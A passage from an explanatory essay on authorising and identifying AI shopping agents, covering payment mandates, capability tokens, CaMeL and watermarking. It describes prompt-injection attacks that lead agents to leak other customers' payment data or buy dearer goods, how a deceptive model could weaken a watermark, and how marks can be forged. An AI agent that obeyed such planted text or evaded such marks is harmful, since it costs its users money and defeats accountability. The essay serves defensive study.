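The mill could use this to allow each agent, say, 100 price checks an hour. It could not link one agent's visits to each other, audit its behaviour or put it on a blocklist. Even if the mill and the Anchor were the same company, that company could not connect a visit to the operator that had registered. Network addresses and behaviour might still identify an agent.

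Anonymity also protects operators that misbehave. Rescorla and Barnes concede that if registration is cheap, an operator can collect many Endorsements and multiply its limit. Patterns of misuse, such as trying stolen passwords on many accounts, become harder to spot. They add that their draft has not yet had significant security analysis. Still, the working group scheduled 40 minutes for it in July 2026, as much as for signed requests (IETF, 2026). The proposals are also connected, since Meunier also co-authored the system that Rescorla and Barnes build on.

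The two approaches suit different tasks. The bakery has to give its name when it orders flour, so an anonymous credential would help it little, while a signature over the whole order would protect both it and the mill. When the bakery's agent is only comparing prices, the mill may need protection from too many requests but has no obvious need to know who is sending them.

Anonymous credentials could also create gatekeepers, because each site has to choose which Anchors to accept. Mozilla's *PACT* describes a closely related system, designed mainly for human visitors, that hides which of a site's accepted Anchors vouched for a visitor. Mozilla acknowledges that this would make it hard for sites to notice a careless Anchor or judge a new one, so they might accept only a few safe choices. It proposes measuring how much abuse comes through each Anchor by adding up encrypted reports that nobody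 can read individually. It also points out that each site could still choose its own Moderator. However, sites can already choose their firewall provider, and that market is still concentrated.

Under Mozilla's plan, an agent's operator could act as an Anchor for its own agents, or an agent could carry its user's credentials. With the user's credentials, the user's limit would apply to the agent's actions, and the site would not have to give the agent more access than the user. That is enough for a site worried only about too much traffic. But the credential would look the same whether the baker or the agent was browsing, so the mill could not use it to tell whether an AI had placed the order.

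## Signed payment permissions and capability security

Web Bot Auth can show the mill which operator's agent is visiting, but not that the bakery's owner allowed the agent to spend money. Google designed its Agent Payments Protocol, or AP2, to prove the owner's permission. It announced the protocol in September 2025 and released the current version, 0.2, in April 2026. Standards work now continues at the FIDO Alliance, an industry group best known for passkeys.

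The protocol is built on mandates, which are signed statements of what the user approved. AP2's *Agentic Payment Protocol (v0.2)* defines two types. A Checkout Mandate covers the goods and goes to the merchant. A Payment Mandate covers the payee, the amount and the card, and goes to the companies that move the money. Either type can be closed, applying to one finished cart, or open, setting limits for a purchase the agent may make later.

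### Who signs a mandate

If the owner is present, a purchase of flour works as follows:

1. The agent fills a cart, and the mill signs the cart with its own key.
2. The agent drafts a Checkout Mandate and a Payment Mandate, both of which contain a hash of the signed cart.
3. A "trusted surface" shows the drafts to the owner. This is a screen controlled by ordinary software, because AP2 treats every AI model as a potential attacker.
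4. The owner approves, for example with a fingerprint, and the trusted surface signs both mandates.
5. The agent sends the Payment Mandate to the credential provider, such as a digital wallet, and gets back a payment token for this purchase.
6. The agent sends the token and the Checkout Mandate to the mill, which starts the payment.

An owner who will be away approves open mandates in advance. These contain the agent's public key, and the agent later signs the closed mandates itself with the matching secret key.

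| Document | Who signs it | Key |
|---|---|---|
| Cart | The merchant | The merchant's |
| Closed mandates, user present | The trusted surface, after the user approves | The user's or the agent provider's |
| Open mandates | The trusted surface, after the user approves | The user's or the agent provider's |
| Closed mandates, user absent | The agent | The agent's, as listed in the open mandates |

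The agent provider is the company that supplies the agent, here the bakery's operator. If an outside issuer, such as a bank, vouches for the owner's key, the operator can't easily approve a purchase alone. If the operator signs with its own key, the mill has only the operator's word that the owner agreed. AP2's *Agent Payments Protocol Documentation* requires the operator to keep that key out of the agent's reach, which protects the mill against a deceptive model but not against a deceptive operator.

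### What the mill and the card network can check

The mill checks the signatures and confirms that the approved cart is the one it signed. If the owner was away, it also checks that the cart meets every limit on goods and merchants. The credential provider checks the Payment Mandate before it releases a token, and if a card network takes part, it checks the mandate too. Both see the payee, the amount and a hash of the cart, but not the goods, so they can't tell whether the bakery bought flour or rye. A checker must treat any kind of limit it doesn't recognise as violated.

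An open mandate can also list five acceptable mills without showing any mill the names of the others. The signer replaces each name with a hash of the name and some random data, and the agent reveals only the name that applies.

No required field in a closed mandate indicates that an AI was involved. If the owner is away, the agent's signature suggests that one was, though a person or a simple script could sign with the same key.

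An agent can also pay without a mandate. The credential provider must see a Payment Mandate before it releases a token, which gives complete mediation over the cards it protects. But if the owner has also given the agent the card number, the agent can enter it on an ordinary checkout page, and the mill receives a payment that looks like any other.

Visa's Trusted Agent Protocol, launched in October 2025, has a narrower purpose. According to *Protocol Deep Dive*, a set of online notes on agent payments, it concentrates on showing that an agent is authentic, using the same kind of signed requests as Web Bot Auth. AP2 is instead about whose authority the agent has, and it leaves the question of which agents a merchant should trust to the surrounding shopping protocol.

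### Passing on a weaker permission

AP2's open mandates resemble capabilities, an older idea in computer security. A capability is an unforgeable token that names a resource and lets its holder use it. The usual alternative is an access list, which records who may do what, so the system has to know who is asking. A system that uses capabilities only has to check the token, as an usher checks a cinema ticket without asking for a name. An open mandate is close to a capability for the bakery's money, except that a thief who copies it also needs the agent's key to use it.

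Someone who holds a capability may want to attenuate it, which means passing on only part of it. *Macaroons* (Birgisson, Politz and colleagues, 2014) introduced a token for web services, called a macaroon, that any holder can weaken by adding restrictions, called caveats, without contacting the issuer.

Macaroons rely on a keyed hash, which combines a message with a secret key to produce a short tag. Nobody can compute the tag without the key, and the tag doesn't reveal the key. The standard method is HMAC.

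AP2's documentation contains a sample Payment Mandate with a limit of $200, one permitted merchant and a life of one hour. Suppose the bakery's bank wanted to set the same limits with a macaroon. K is a secret key that only the bank knows, and each tag serves as the key for the next line:

```
T0 = HMAC(K,  "permission 5821")
T1 = HMAC(T0, "amount <= 200 USD")
T2 = HMAC(T1, "payee = mill.example")
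T3 = HMAC(T2, "time < 2026-11-30 10:00 UTC")
```

The bank computes T0 and T1 and gives the owner the first two lines of text with T1. The owner adds the line about the mill, computes T2, and passes the longer text and T2 to the purchasing agent. At nine on Monday, the purchasing agent adds the time limit, computes T3, and hands the payment to a second agent, passing on all four lines with T3 but not T2.

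To pay, the second agent sends the bank the four lines and T3. The bank recomputes the chain from K and compares the result with T3. It then checks that the payment satisfies every line.

Suppose the second agent tries to get more time. If it deletes the last line, the bank will expect T2 as the tag. The agent has only T3, and it can't work out T2 from T3 because T2 was the key to the hash that produced T3. If it changes 10:00 to 18:00, it needs a new final tag, which it also can't compute without T2. It can add a line that reads "amount <= 2000 USD", using T3 as the key, but the bank will still enforce the $200 line. Any holder can therefore add limits but can't remove the ones it received.

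Caveats can also require proof from a third party. For example, the owner could make the permission valid only with a fresh confirmation from an approval service on the owner's phone. Birgisson and colleagues regard these third-party caveats as their main innovation.

Macaroons have two drawbacks for payments. First, only the bank can verify one, because verification requires the secret key K, so the mill would have to ask the bank. AP2 uses public-key signatures, which the mill, the credential provider and the network can each check. Second, a macaroon is a bearer token, so anyone who copies it can use it unless a caveat prevents this. However, AP2 does not yet specify how one shopping agent passes a mandate to another, and macaroons handle this kind of delegation well.

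The four lines limit each payment but not the total, so the second agent could pay the mill $200 ten times before ten o'clock unless the bank keeps count. AP2 has a separate budget limit for repeated purchases, which also requires someone to add up the earlier ones. Under AP2, the agent's software is not supposed to use an open mandate for a single purchase more than once. The credential provider, the network and the processor may refuse a second use, but AP2 doesn't require them to. An operator should find out whether they do, since software that an attacker controls won't follow the rule.

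### The confused deputy

Hardy's *The Confused Deputy* describes the problem that capabilities address, drawing on experience at Tymshare, a company that sold time on shared computers. A compiler there had permission to write to its own directory because it kept usage statistics there. Users could name a file for the compiler's debugging output. One user gave the name of the company's billing file, which was in the same directory. The user had no right to write to that file, but the compiler did, so the operating system let the compiler overwrite the billing records.

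Hardy calls the compiler a confused deputy because it had authority from two sources and could not tell the operating system which one it was using. It was supposed to write the debugging output with the user's authority and the statistics with its own. With capabilities, the user would have to give the compiler a token for the output file instead of the file's name. The user had no token for the billing file, so they could not have made the compiler write to it.

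Louck, Dvir and Stulman (2026), in *Signing the Transaction but Not the Decision*, found almost the same flaw in AP2's sample software. The shopping agent looks up a customer's payment methods by sending the wallet an email address. The researchers put text in a product description telling the agent to look up a second customer's address as well. The wallet answered because the request came from the agent. In 50 trials with the low-cost Gemini model that the samples used by default, the attack exposed the second customer's payment method 90% of the time. (The researchers had improved the wording over three rounds, starting from a success rate of 32%, so this shows what a persistent attacker can achieve, not a typical result.)

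Their remedy also comes from Hardy. Instead of sending an email address, the agent receives a single-use token tied to its own customer's session, so it can't name anyone else. They acknowledge that a simpler check by the wallet would also stop the leak, though it wouldn't stop someone from reusing a token elsewhere.

A prompt-injected agent with a valid mandate is also a confused deputy, because it uses the owner's authority to buy what a web page has chosen. If the page contains an instruction to pay fraud.example, a mandate that permits payments only to the mill prevents the payment, since the same token grants the permission and names the payee. But if a flour brand writes its own product descriptions on the mill's site and falsely claims that the ordinary flour has been discontinued, the agent buys the brand's more expensive flour for $190, and the mandate permits the purchase because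 it is within every limit.

The record of this order is genuine and names the right owner and agent, but it doesn't show that the owner wanted the cheaper flour. *Whispers of Wealth* (2026), an early study of prompt injection against AP2, points out that the protocol gives strong guarantees about what an agent executes but does not constrain how the agent decides.

Louck and colleagues tested false claims of this kind in 90 scenarios. Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite recommended the more expensive product in 73% of them, GPT-5.5 in 41% and Claude Opus 5 in 1%. Refusing to follow instructions hidden in web pages offers little protection, because these claims contain no instructions, and the model has to reject a plausible statement about stock instead. Google's consumer assistant rejected one such claim in all eight trials when the researchers pasted it into the chat, but accepted it in all twelve trials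 when it read the same claim on a web page.

### Approving the exact purchase

Showing the owner the finished cart works well as a remedy for some errors. An owner who expected 200 kilograms will probably notice an order for 2,000 or an unfamiliar payee, if the trusted surface displays them clearly and the owner reads them.

It works less well for the discontinued flour. The screen accurately shows a real product and its price, but it doesn't show the cheaper flour or the claim that led the agent to reject it, so the owner approves the agent's choice without seeing the comparison behind it. Louck and colleagues checked 68 carts from successful attacks of this kind against the products and prices on display. All 68 passed, because the carts themselves contained no errors.

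They therefore propose asking the user whenever an agent picks a product that costs more than the cheapest one that meets the request. This rule was bound to flag all 68 carts, because the attacks always promoted a more expensive product. It also interrupted all 16 legitimate purchases of a premium product where the user had set no budget, but none of the 8 where the user had set one. The researchers conclude that users can avoid needless questions by stating a budget, without losing protection. That seems too optimistic because, as they describe the rule, a budget counts as approval for anything within it, so an owner with a $200 budget would not be asked about the $190 flour.

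An attacker can also influence what the owner approves. Aviv, Gandh and colleagues (2026) demonstrated such an attack in *Beyond the Mandate*, using an AP2 test system they built because they found no complete public one. A user asks for a camera costing no more than $50. The merchant claims in its catalogue that the purchase may need "headroom" of up to $80 and that the payee will become clear at checkout. The agent drafts an open mandate with an $80 ceiling and no restriction on the payee. A second agent, meant to compare the draft with the request, raises no objection because a software update has loosened its instructions. The user sees the ceiling, accepts the explanation and approves. The merchant then charges $80 for the $50 camera.

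The trusted surface hid nothing in this attack, and every signature was valid. According to AP2, the stored mandates and receipts can serve as evidence of what the user saw. But in a dispute, the merchant could use this evidence against a user who had asked for a $50 limit. The researchers recommend that ordinary software, not a model, compare the draft with the user's own limit and reject a higher limit unless the user explicitly asks for it.

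Approving every purchase also removes much of the reason for having an agent. AP2 notes that an ordinary checkout page can often replace the mandates if the user approves the final cart. An owner who confirms forty routine orders a month will probably stop reading them.

### Limits while the owner is away

When the owner is absent, protection depends entirely on the limits. AP2 assumes that nobody can reliably prevent prompt injection and relies on limits to cap the possible loss. Louck and colleagues tested this by applying AP2's payee and amount limits to purchases that attackers had already corrupted, using results from 27 models.

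| What the attacker changed | Cases | Did the limits stop it? |
|---|---|---|
| Sent the payment to another payee | 634 | Yes, all of them, with a list of allowed payees |
| Raised the price from $349 to about $401 | 534 | Yes, all of them, with a ceiling at the original price |
| Added an unwanted item without changing the total | 597 | No |
| Promoted a dearer product | 567 | Yes with a tight ceiling, not with a generous one |

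These results support AP2's argument within its scope. The limits stopped theft by outsiders and large overcharges, but a dishonest merchant on the allowed list could still do some harm. The limits also work only if they are set. AP2's sample agent for purchases with the user absent sets both, but the one for purchases with the user present leaves them empty.

An open Checkout Mandate can be much tighter than this, because it can list the exact products and quantities the owner will accept. If it lists only ordinary bread flour, the false claim about discontinued stock achieves nothing. But if that flour really has been discontinued, the agent can't buy a substitute and the bakery runs out. Leaving more to the agent's judgement gives an attacker more ways to manipulate what it buys.

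### CaMeL

A payment limit takes effect at the end of the agent's work. *Defeating Prompt Injections by Design* (2025), by Debenedetti and colleagues from Google, Google DeepMind and ETH Zurich, proposes a system called CaMeL that intervenes earlier. CaMeL tracks where each piece of data came from and restricts what that data may influence.

Suppose the owner asks for 200 kilograms of the mill's cheapest bread flour. CaMeL would handle this in four steps:

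1. A "privileged" model reads the owner's request, but no web pages, and writes a short program to fetch the price list, find the cheapest bread flour and order 200 kilograms of it from the mill.
2. A "quarantined" model reads the price list and picks out the product. It can't use any tools.
3. The software that runs the program tags each value with its source. The quantity came from the owner, and the product came from the mill's website.
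4. Before the order goes out, the software checks the tags against a policy. For example, the payee and the quantity must come from the owner, but the product may come from the price list.

An instruction hidden in the price list can't raise the order to 2,000 kilograms, because the model that reads the list doesn't write any of the program. In Hardy's terms, CaMeL keeps the deputy's two sources of authority separate. CaMeL's "capabilities" are these tags on data, which differ somewhat from tokens like macaroons, but both restrict authority without relying on the model's judgement.

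AgentDojo is a benchmark in which agents do tasks such as handling email and making bank transfers while attackers plant instructions in what they read. CaMeL completed 77% of the tasks with provable security, compared with 84% for an undefended system. That is a small loss in exchange for protection that doesn't depend on recognising an attack. However, somebody has to write and update the policies, and users who see too many approval requests may begin to accept them without checking them.

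Louck and colleagues also argue that defences which check a model's decisions with further model calls are too slow or expensive for a payment gateway, and they count CaMeL among these defences. This matters less to the agent's operator, who already pays for many model calls per purchase. The mill's problem is that CaMeL runs on the operator's side, so the mill can't tell whether a given agent uses it.

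CaMeL probably wouldn't stop the false claim about discontinued flour either. The owner asked the agent to choose from the price list, so the policy has to let the list influence the choice, and a stricter policy would stop the agent from choosing at all. The quarantined model may then treat the false claim in the list as true.

### Limits or names

Capability security suggests that restricting what an agent can do matters more than knowing that it is an AI. AP2 partly follows this approach. Its documentation describes the protocol as constraining agents "without them having to be inherently trustworthy". If the mill receives a valid permission for $200 of flour, it may not matter much whether a person, a script or a language model sent it.

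The best argument for this view is that an agent trying to hide has good reason to leave out its AI label but no reason to leave out a required permission. The mill can refuse an order that lacks the permission, whereas it learns little from a missing label.

The reply is that limits reduce harm but don't show who should be held responsible for the harm that remains. If the bakery's agent buys $190 of unwanted flour, somebody has to bear the loss and find out what went wrong. Chan and colleagues compare linking an agent to a person or company with putting a licence plate on a car. A plate helps the police find a speeding driver, though it doesn't prevent speeding. They also warn about people who create many false identities. A $200 limit offers little protection against someone who obtains a thousand permissions under invented names.

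The bank can verify that somebody added the one-hour limit to a macaroon, but the chain of tags doesn't show whether it was the owner or one of the agents. A delegation token can record both the limit and the names of the parties. Otsuka and colleagues explain that such a token traces an agent's authority back to a person or organisation and can identify the agent in a field called "act", for actor. As with macaroons, each handover should narrow what the next agent may do, but no deployed protocol can yet verify a long chain of handovers.

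The recorded name must also be that of the actual caller. In another demonstration by Aviv and colleagues, a camera shop and its competitor use the same payment platform. The competitor gets the credential provider to perform operations reserved for others, because the provider trusts any call that arrives over the platform's channel. This is another confused deputy problem, and only the platform's name appears in the records. The proposed remedy would combine both approaches by requiring every call to carry the caller's signature and a permission for that one transaction.

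For purchases, limits should come first because they work even when the agent's identity is wrong or missing. Names are still needed to resolve disputes over purchases the limits allow. But limits only help where someone controls access to a resource, such as the bakery's money. An agent can post a hundred fake reviews of the mill without the mill's permission, and there may be no payment to refuse.

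## Watermarks in text and in an agent's choices

A person who reads a fake review of the mill usually sees only its words. Any signature that software sent with the review stays on the website's server. A text watermark hides the label in the choice of words, so the label stays with the text wherever it appears. Researchers have since applied the same idea to actions by hiding a label in an agent's choice of tools.

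### How a key marks a text

A language model writes in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At each step the model gives every token in its vocabulary a probability, and separate software called the sampler uses those probabilities to draw one at random. *Sequential Behavioral Watermarking for LLM Agents* (An, Park and colleagues, 2026) describes the best-known watermark, which Kirchenbauer and colleagues introduced in 2023. The sampler uses a secret key to split the vocabulary into a green list and a red list, then makes the green tokens more likely.

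Suppose the bakery's agent has written "We need the flour by", and the key has put "Thursday" on the green list. The sampler triples the weight of green tokens and rescales the results to add up to 100%:

| Next word | List | Model's probability | New weight | Probability after rescaling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Friday | Red | 50% | 0.5 | 31% |
| Thursday | Green | 30% | 0.9 | 56% |
| tomorrow | Red | 20% | 0.2 | 13% |

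The sampler derives the lists from the key and the preceding text, so they change from one position to the next. No word is always green, and a reader without the key sees nothing odd.

The detector needs the key and the text, but not the model. If each list holds half the vocabulary, someone who writes without the key will choose a green token about half the time. In 100 tokens, about 50 will be green, with a standard deviation of √(100 × 0.5 × 0.5) = 5. If the detector counts 70, that is four standard deviations above the expected number, and chance would produce 70 or more in only about one in 25,000 texts.

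Watermarks are harder to detect in short messages. An order of 16 tokens with 11 green ones has nearly the same green share, but chance would produce a share that high about one time in ten. Watermarks are also weaker when the model has only one likely next token. If "flour" is red and has a 99.9% probability of coming next, tripling the weight of every green token still leaves "flour" at 99.7% or more.

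Some watermarks leave the token probabilities unchanged. The sampler takes the random numbers it needs from a generator that runs on the secret key, and someone with the key can later check whether the tokens fit those numbers. Song and Shahabi (2025) warn in *Ideal Attribution and Faithful Watermarks for Language Models* that guarantees of unchanged probabilities can cover only a single response, whereas users normally have long conversations. Watermarks do work at scale. An and colleagues mention that Google tested its SynthID-Text system on nearly 20 million Gemini responses.

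The sampler applies the mark after the model has computed its probabilities, so the watermark doesn't depend on the model's cooperation. If a deceptive model writes "I typed this myself", the sentence will still carry the watermark. In principle, the model could weaken the mark by putting almost all its probability on one token at every step, which leaves the sampler almost no choice. A person who downloads the model's weights, the numbers that make up the trained model, can more easily avoid the mark entirely by running them with an ordinary sampler.

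### What a detected watermark proves

If the detector flags a review, the mill will want to know whether the model really wrote it. Lin, Shahabi and Song (2026), in *Unforgeable Watermarks for Language Models via Robust Signatures*, distinguish three properties that bear on this:

- Soundness means that someone who acts independently of the keys cannot write text that the detector wrongly flags.
- Robustness means that an attacker cannot hide a watermark by making mild changes to the text.
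- Unforgeability means that an attacker who has seen watermarked text cannot produce something very different from all of it that the detector still flags.

Soundness protects a person who has never had contact with the watermarked model. Song and Shahabi consider that too narrow, because hardly anyone can avoid such contact now. Soundness also doesn't protect against deliberate framing. Rahaman, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Session-Bound Behavioral Watermarking for Autonomous LLM Agents*, cite an attack in which researchers queried a watermarked model, approximately learned its watermarking rules and produced text with a forged watermark for under $50, with an average success rate above 80%.

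Lin and colleagues combine robustness and unforgeability in one statement:

```
Ver(vk, ζ) = 1   ⟺   there is a pair (x, y) in T with Φ(ζ, y) = 1
```

Here ζ is the text under test, and Ver is the detector, which uses the verification key vk and returns 1 if it finds the watermark. T is the list of all prompts x and responses y that the attacker has exchanged with the watermarked model. Φ(ζ, y) = 1 means that ζ is close to y or to some part of it. The detector therefore flags the attacker's text if and only if it is close to something the model wrote for that attacker. This combines robustness (right to left), which requires the detector to flag close copies, with unforgeability (left to right), which requires it to flag nothing else. Except with negligible probability, this must hold against every attacker with realistic computing power, even one who has vk.

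The word "close" is needed because robustness conflicts with the strict unforgeability of an ordinary digital signature. Under the strict rule, any text that passes the check is a forgery if the signer never signed it, but a robust watermark must let slightly changed versions of signed text pass. Earlier unforgeable watermarks kept the strict rule. The sampler signed one block of text and hid the signature in the word choices of the next, so changing a single bit of the first block made the check fail.

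Lin and colleagues replace the ordinary signature with a robust one. It relies on a property-preserving hash, which does something normal hashes are designed to prevent: by comparing the hashes of two texts, anyone can tell whether the texts are close. The watermark then works like this:

1. The sampler generates a block of text normally.
2. It computes the block's property-preserving hash and signs that hash with an ordinary digital signature. The hash and the signature together form the robust signature.
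3. It hides the robust signature in the word choices of the next block, then signs that block too, and so on to the end.
4. The detector extracts a robust signature from each block after the first and checks that the ordinary signature is valid for the hash.
5. It hashes the preceding block as received and checks that this hash and the signed one belong to close texts.

To pass off an unrelated text, an attacker would have to break the digital signature by signing a new hash without the key, or break the hash by finding a text far from the original whose hash still compares as close. Both are supposed to be infeasible.

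A small edit can change what a text says while leaving it close to the original. If someone changes "200 kilograms" to "900 kilograms" in a long watermarked email, the detector still flags the email as the model's work because so little has changed. Lin and colleagues therefore add recoverability. With a suitable hash, the detector can identify which bits changed and reconstruct the original, so the mill would see that the model wrote "200". In their own example, a teacher recovers the AI text behind a student's essay to judge whether the student used AI in a permitted way.

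The guarantees have limits that matter for ordinary writing:

- Closeness counts only substituted bits. Deleting one word near the start pushes all the later text out of line with its blocks, and a paraphrase changes far too much. Lin and colleagues expect that a version tolerating insertions and deletions is within reach.
- Nothing signs the last block, so a successful check guarantees only that the earlier blocks are close to a genuine response.
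- Each block must be much longer than the signature it hides, and the known hiding methods need text with many plausible next words. A two-line flour order would be too short.
- If anyone can run the detector, the proven tolerance is lower, because the share of bits that may change shrinks as the blocks get longer.

The scheme needs varied text for robustness but not for unforgeability. On predictable text, it may fail to detect its own watermarks but will still reject forgeries.

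Song and Shahabi compare watermarks with an ideal record of everything a model has ever written. A provider could look up any text in this record and apply an explicit rule about how much copying counts. They call such a record unrealistic, but it is a useful standard because it shows what even a perfect watermark could not detect. The record would not reveal a replay of Monday's flour order, and it would contain nothing from models that other people run at home.

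### A signature that nobody has to add

Finlayson, Ren and Swayamdipta (2025), in *Every Language Model Has a Forgery-Resistant Signature*, describe a mark that is already present in almost all current models. Near the end of its computation, a model rescales a vector to a fixed length, which places it on a high-dimensional sphere. The last layer then stretches and rotates this sphere into an ellipse. Each model has its own ellipse, and its complete set of next-token log probabilities always lies on it. In a test with four well-known open models, each model's outputs lay several orders of magnitude closer to its own ellipse than to the others. The method also distinguished a finished model from its own previous checkpoint.

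An attacker without the model's weights would have to find the ellipse before producing new probabilities on it. Finlayson and colleagues estimate that for a model with 70 billion parameters, this would take more than 33 million samples, which would cost over $16 million at OpenAI's September 2025 prices. Fitting the ellipse to those samples would take thousands of years with known methods. They use the term "forgery-resistant" rather than "unforgeable" because the difficulty grows only polynomially with the size of the model and someone may find a shortcut.

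The signature doesn't replace the work of Lin and colleagues, because it is in the probabilities rather than the text. The mill receives an email containing only the token chosen at each step, not the probabilities of the other tokens. Most providers don't release these probabilities. OpenAI was the only major commercial provider that did, for a few models and with workarounds. Changing the probabilities also erases the signature, and an attacker can save genuine sets of probabilities and arrange them so that their top tokens spell a new message.

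The signature also doesn't protect models with public weights, since anyone can run them and produce genuine probabilities. For a closed model, checking the signature requires the secret ellipse, and anyone who has the ellipse can also forge the signature. Finlayson and colleagues suggest that providers might have to give their ellipse to a trusted third party, which could settle disputes over whether a model produced a harmful output. That could work if the user had saved the probabilities. A watermark has to be added by the provider, usually in the sampler and occasionally by training it into the weights, but it survives in the text that people keep.

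### Hiding a label in an agent's choices

Much of what an agent does leaves outsiders no text to check for a watermark. It may write several hundred tokens of reasoning before it decides to open a product page, but the shop sees only the page request. An and colleagues cite a survey of 29 commercial agent platforms in which 82.8% showed outsiders only the agent's actions. Outsiders would not see a watermark in the reasoning, and favouring certain tokens to create it hardly affects which tool the agent picks.

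A behavioural watermark puts the signal in the actions themselves. Huang, Tan and colleagues (2026), in *AgentMark*, do this without making any action more or less likely. At each step the software asks the model to list its options with probabilities. In their example, an agent that is buying a ticket gives "search" 40%, "book" 25%, "pay" 15%, "check in" 12% and "modify" 8%. AgentMark rearranges these probabilities into pools in which every option is equally likely:

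| Options in the pool | Chance of using the pool |
|---|---|
| Search | 15% |
| Search, book | 20% |
| Search, book, pay | 9% |
| Search, book, pay, check in | 16% |
| All five | 40% |

A number derived from the secret key decides which pool to use. Bits of a hidden identifier, scrambled with the key so that they look random, then decide which option to take from that pool. In the example, the software uses the pool of five, hides two bits and checks in. The overall probability of each option stays the same. For "Search", it is 15% + 20%/2 + 9%/3 + 16%/4 + 40%/5 = 40%. A verifier with the key and a log of the options, probabilities and choices can repeat the draw and recover the bits.

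AgentMark preserved performance by leaving the probabilities unchanged. On simulated household tasks, agents succeeded 89.3% of the time with AgentMark and 89.5% without a watermark. An older watermark that favoured certain actions reduced the success rate to 78.8%, because small distortions add up over a long task. But AgentMark stored only about 1.2 bits per step in the household tasks and 0.5 on ToolBench, a benchmark in which agents call online services. At about five bits per ToolBench task, an eight-bit identifier, enough for 256 owners, needs about two tasks.

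A step can't carry a mark if the agent has only one sensible choice. If "search" has a probability of 100%, the only pool contains one option, so the hidden bits can't affect what happens. This isn't a fault in AgentMark, because the agent would do the same thing with or without a watermark and no test could tell the difference. A step can carry no more information than the uncertainty in the choice, which is called entropy. A choice between two actions with probabilities of 99% and 1% has an entropy of about 0.08 bits, so eight bits would take about 100 such steps.

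An owner who specifies the flour, the quantity and the mill leaves the bakery's agent few decisions, and a tight payment mandate leaves it fewer still. These limits protect the owner's money but may often leave little room for a watermark. AgentMark also relies on the model to write the list of probabilities, so a deceptive model could avoid the mark by giving one option a probability of 100% every time.

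### Logs with missing or renamed steps

A verifier must match each action to its keyed choice. Some older schemes use the step number to do this. If someone deletes the fourth step, the detector compares the old fifth step with the list for the fourth, and every later comparison is wrong too.

An and colleagues avoid this by deriving the favoured actions from the key and the agent's last three actions. They use eight overlapping lists and favour an action more if it appears on more of them. The detector then checks, for every run of four consecutive actions in the log, whether the last action was on the lists for the three before it. Deleting one step spoils at most four of these comparisons.

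The simple test for green tokens would be misleading because an agent's actions depend on one another. Instead, the detector scores the log with the real key and with 1,000 random wrong keys. If the real key scores higher than all the wrong ones, the chance of a false alarm is at most about one in 1,000. The real key did so in eight of the nine combinations of model and benchmark that An and colleagues tried. In the ninth, the chance of a false alarm was about one in 100.

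Their detector still needs the exact name of each action. If a marketplace renames "search_products" as "find_items" in its logs, the comparison fails even though the agent did the same thing. Ji, Wan and colleagues (2026), in *Semantic Behavioral Watermarking*, address this by grouping actions by meaning. They used a public language tool to turn the descriptions of 2,128 online tools into lists of numbers, and sorted these into 100 clusters. The key marks some clusters as green, depending on the cluster of the previous action. At 95% of steps, the software picks a green option from those the model already considered possible, if there is one. A renamed tool usually stays in its cluster, so the mark survives.

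Ji and colleagues tested five small models from four companies. The figures below show how often the detector found the watermark in sets of logs pooled from 20 tasks each, at a false alarm rate of about 1%.

| Condition of the logs | Watermark on exact actions | Watermark on clusters |
|---|---|---|
| Unchanged | 1.00 | 0.71–0.84 |
| Tools renamed and described differently | 0.05–0.17 | 0.49–0.66 |
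| 30% of steps deleted | 0.81–0.93 | 0.45–0.59 |
| Both | 0.03–0.08 | 0.21–0.34 |

Clusters greatly improve the results for rewritten logs but worsen them for all others. The result for rewritten logs was better in the household simulation, at 0.92–0.97 against 0.00–0.01. However, the watermark changes what the agent does. On ToolBench, the marked agent made the same choice as the unmarked one only 72–83% of the time. That may be harmless when the agent is choosing between interchangeable search tools, but a bakery might not accept it when its agent is choosing a supplier.

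### Framing someone else's agent

A behavioural watermark can also lead people to blame the wrong party. A rival that has seen logs of the bakery's agent might work out which choices the watermark favours, then have its own agent make similar ones. Ji and colleagues write that earlier work on agent watermarks had covered only removal, not forgery.

Their own simplest design was easy to forge. The clusters are public, so an attacker could see from one log which of them were green and choose new actions accordingly, and this worked every time. They therefore replaced the public clusters with secret bins:

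```
bin(a) = H(sk, quantize(R · E(a)))
```

E(a) is the list of numbers that represents the meaning of action a. R is a secret set of planes that divide the space of meanings, and "quantize" records which side of each plane the action falls on. H hashes these records together with the secret key sk. Without R and sk, an attacker can't tell which bin a new action belongs to.

| What the attacker does | How often the forgery passes |
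|---|---|
| Chooses new actions, public clusters | 100% |
| Chooses new actions, 8 secret planes | 21% |
| Chooses new actions, 64 secret planes | 1.2% |
| Copies the victim's steps in shuffled order | 0% |
| Copies long unbroken segments | 62–94% |
| Builds new sequences from observed transitions (chained replay) | 76–98% |

The 1.2% is no higher than the rate of false alarms, so the attacker gained nothing from having seen the logs. But that figure comes from the best of six combinations of benchmark and language tool, and the worst let through about 9%. Ji and colleagues tested shuffled copying on only one model.

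Chained replay still works because the attacker doesn't have to guess. The attacker notes which kind of action followed which in the victim's logs, then strings these pairs together in a new order. The key favoured nearly all of these pairs, so the detector finds the watermark about as often as it does in the owner's own logs (88–98% of cases). Making the mark depend on more of the preceding actions doesn't help much, because the attacker can record longer sequences. When the mark depended on the five preceding actions, the forgery still passed 73% of the time.

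The scheme is "forgery-resistant" only against attackers who don't copy. Ji and colleagues exclude copying from their main claim, arguing that a replayed log really is the victim's output and that detecting it is therefore correct. That is fair for an exact copy, but chained replay produces sequences that the victim's agent never carried out, and a mill that received one would blame the wrong bakery.

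Rahaman and colleagues designed AgentAnchor to make old logs useless to a forger. The system gives every session a new public number. At each step, it computes a keyed hash of that number and the kinds of pages the agent has recently seen, and uses the result to determine which actions to favour. In a new session the agent favours different actions even if it sees the same pages, so what an attacker learned from one session doesn't apply to the next.

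Rahaman and colleagues let attackers study 200 logs and then alter 50 unmarked ones to look like the owner's work. When the attackers had already seen the sessions they were forging, the detector wrongly found the claimed owner's mark in 44 logs and attributed 25 to the owner. When the altered logs had new session numbers, it found the mark in one and attributed none to the owner. Chained replay from old sessions should fail for the same reason, although they didn't test that attack.

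AgentAnchor acknowledges that it doesn't stop anyone from resubmitting an old log with its old session number, so someone else has to make sure that the number is new. A marketplace could issue the numbers and keep track of used ones, as a website can with the nonces in signed requests. If an attacker then put a new number on an old log, the detector would look for different choices and wouldn't find the watermark.

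The same fragility makes the mark easy to remove. In the household simulation, deleting the session number or renaming the actions reduced detection from 46 of 50 logs to none. In a simulated online shop, single shopping trips often contained too little evidence even without interference. The detector attributed 13 of 30 single trips to the right owner and none to a wrong one. When given groups of five trips, it attributed all six groups correctly.

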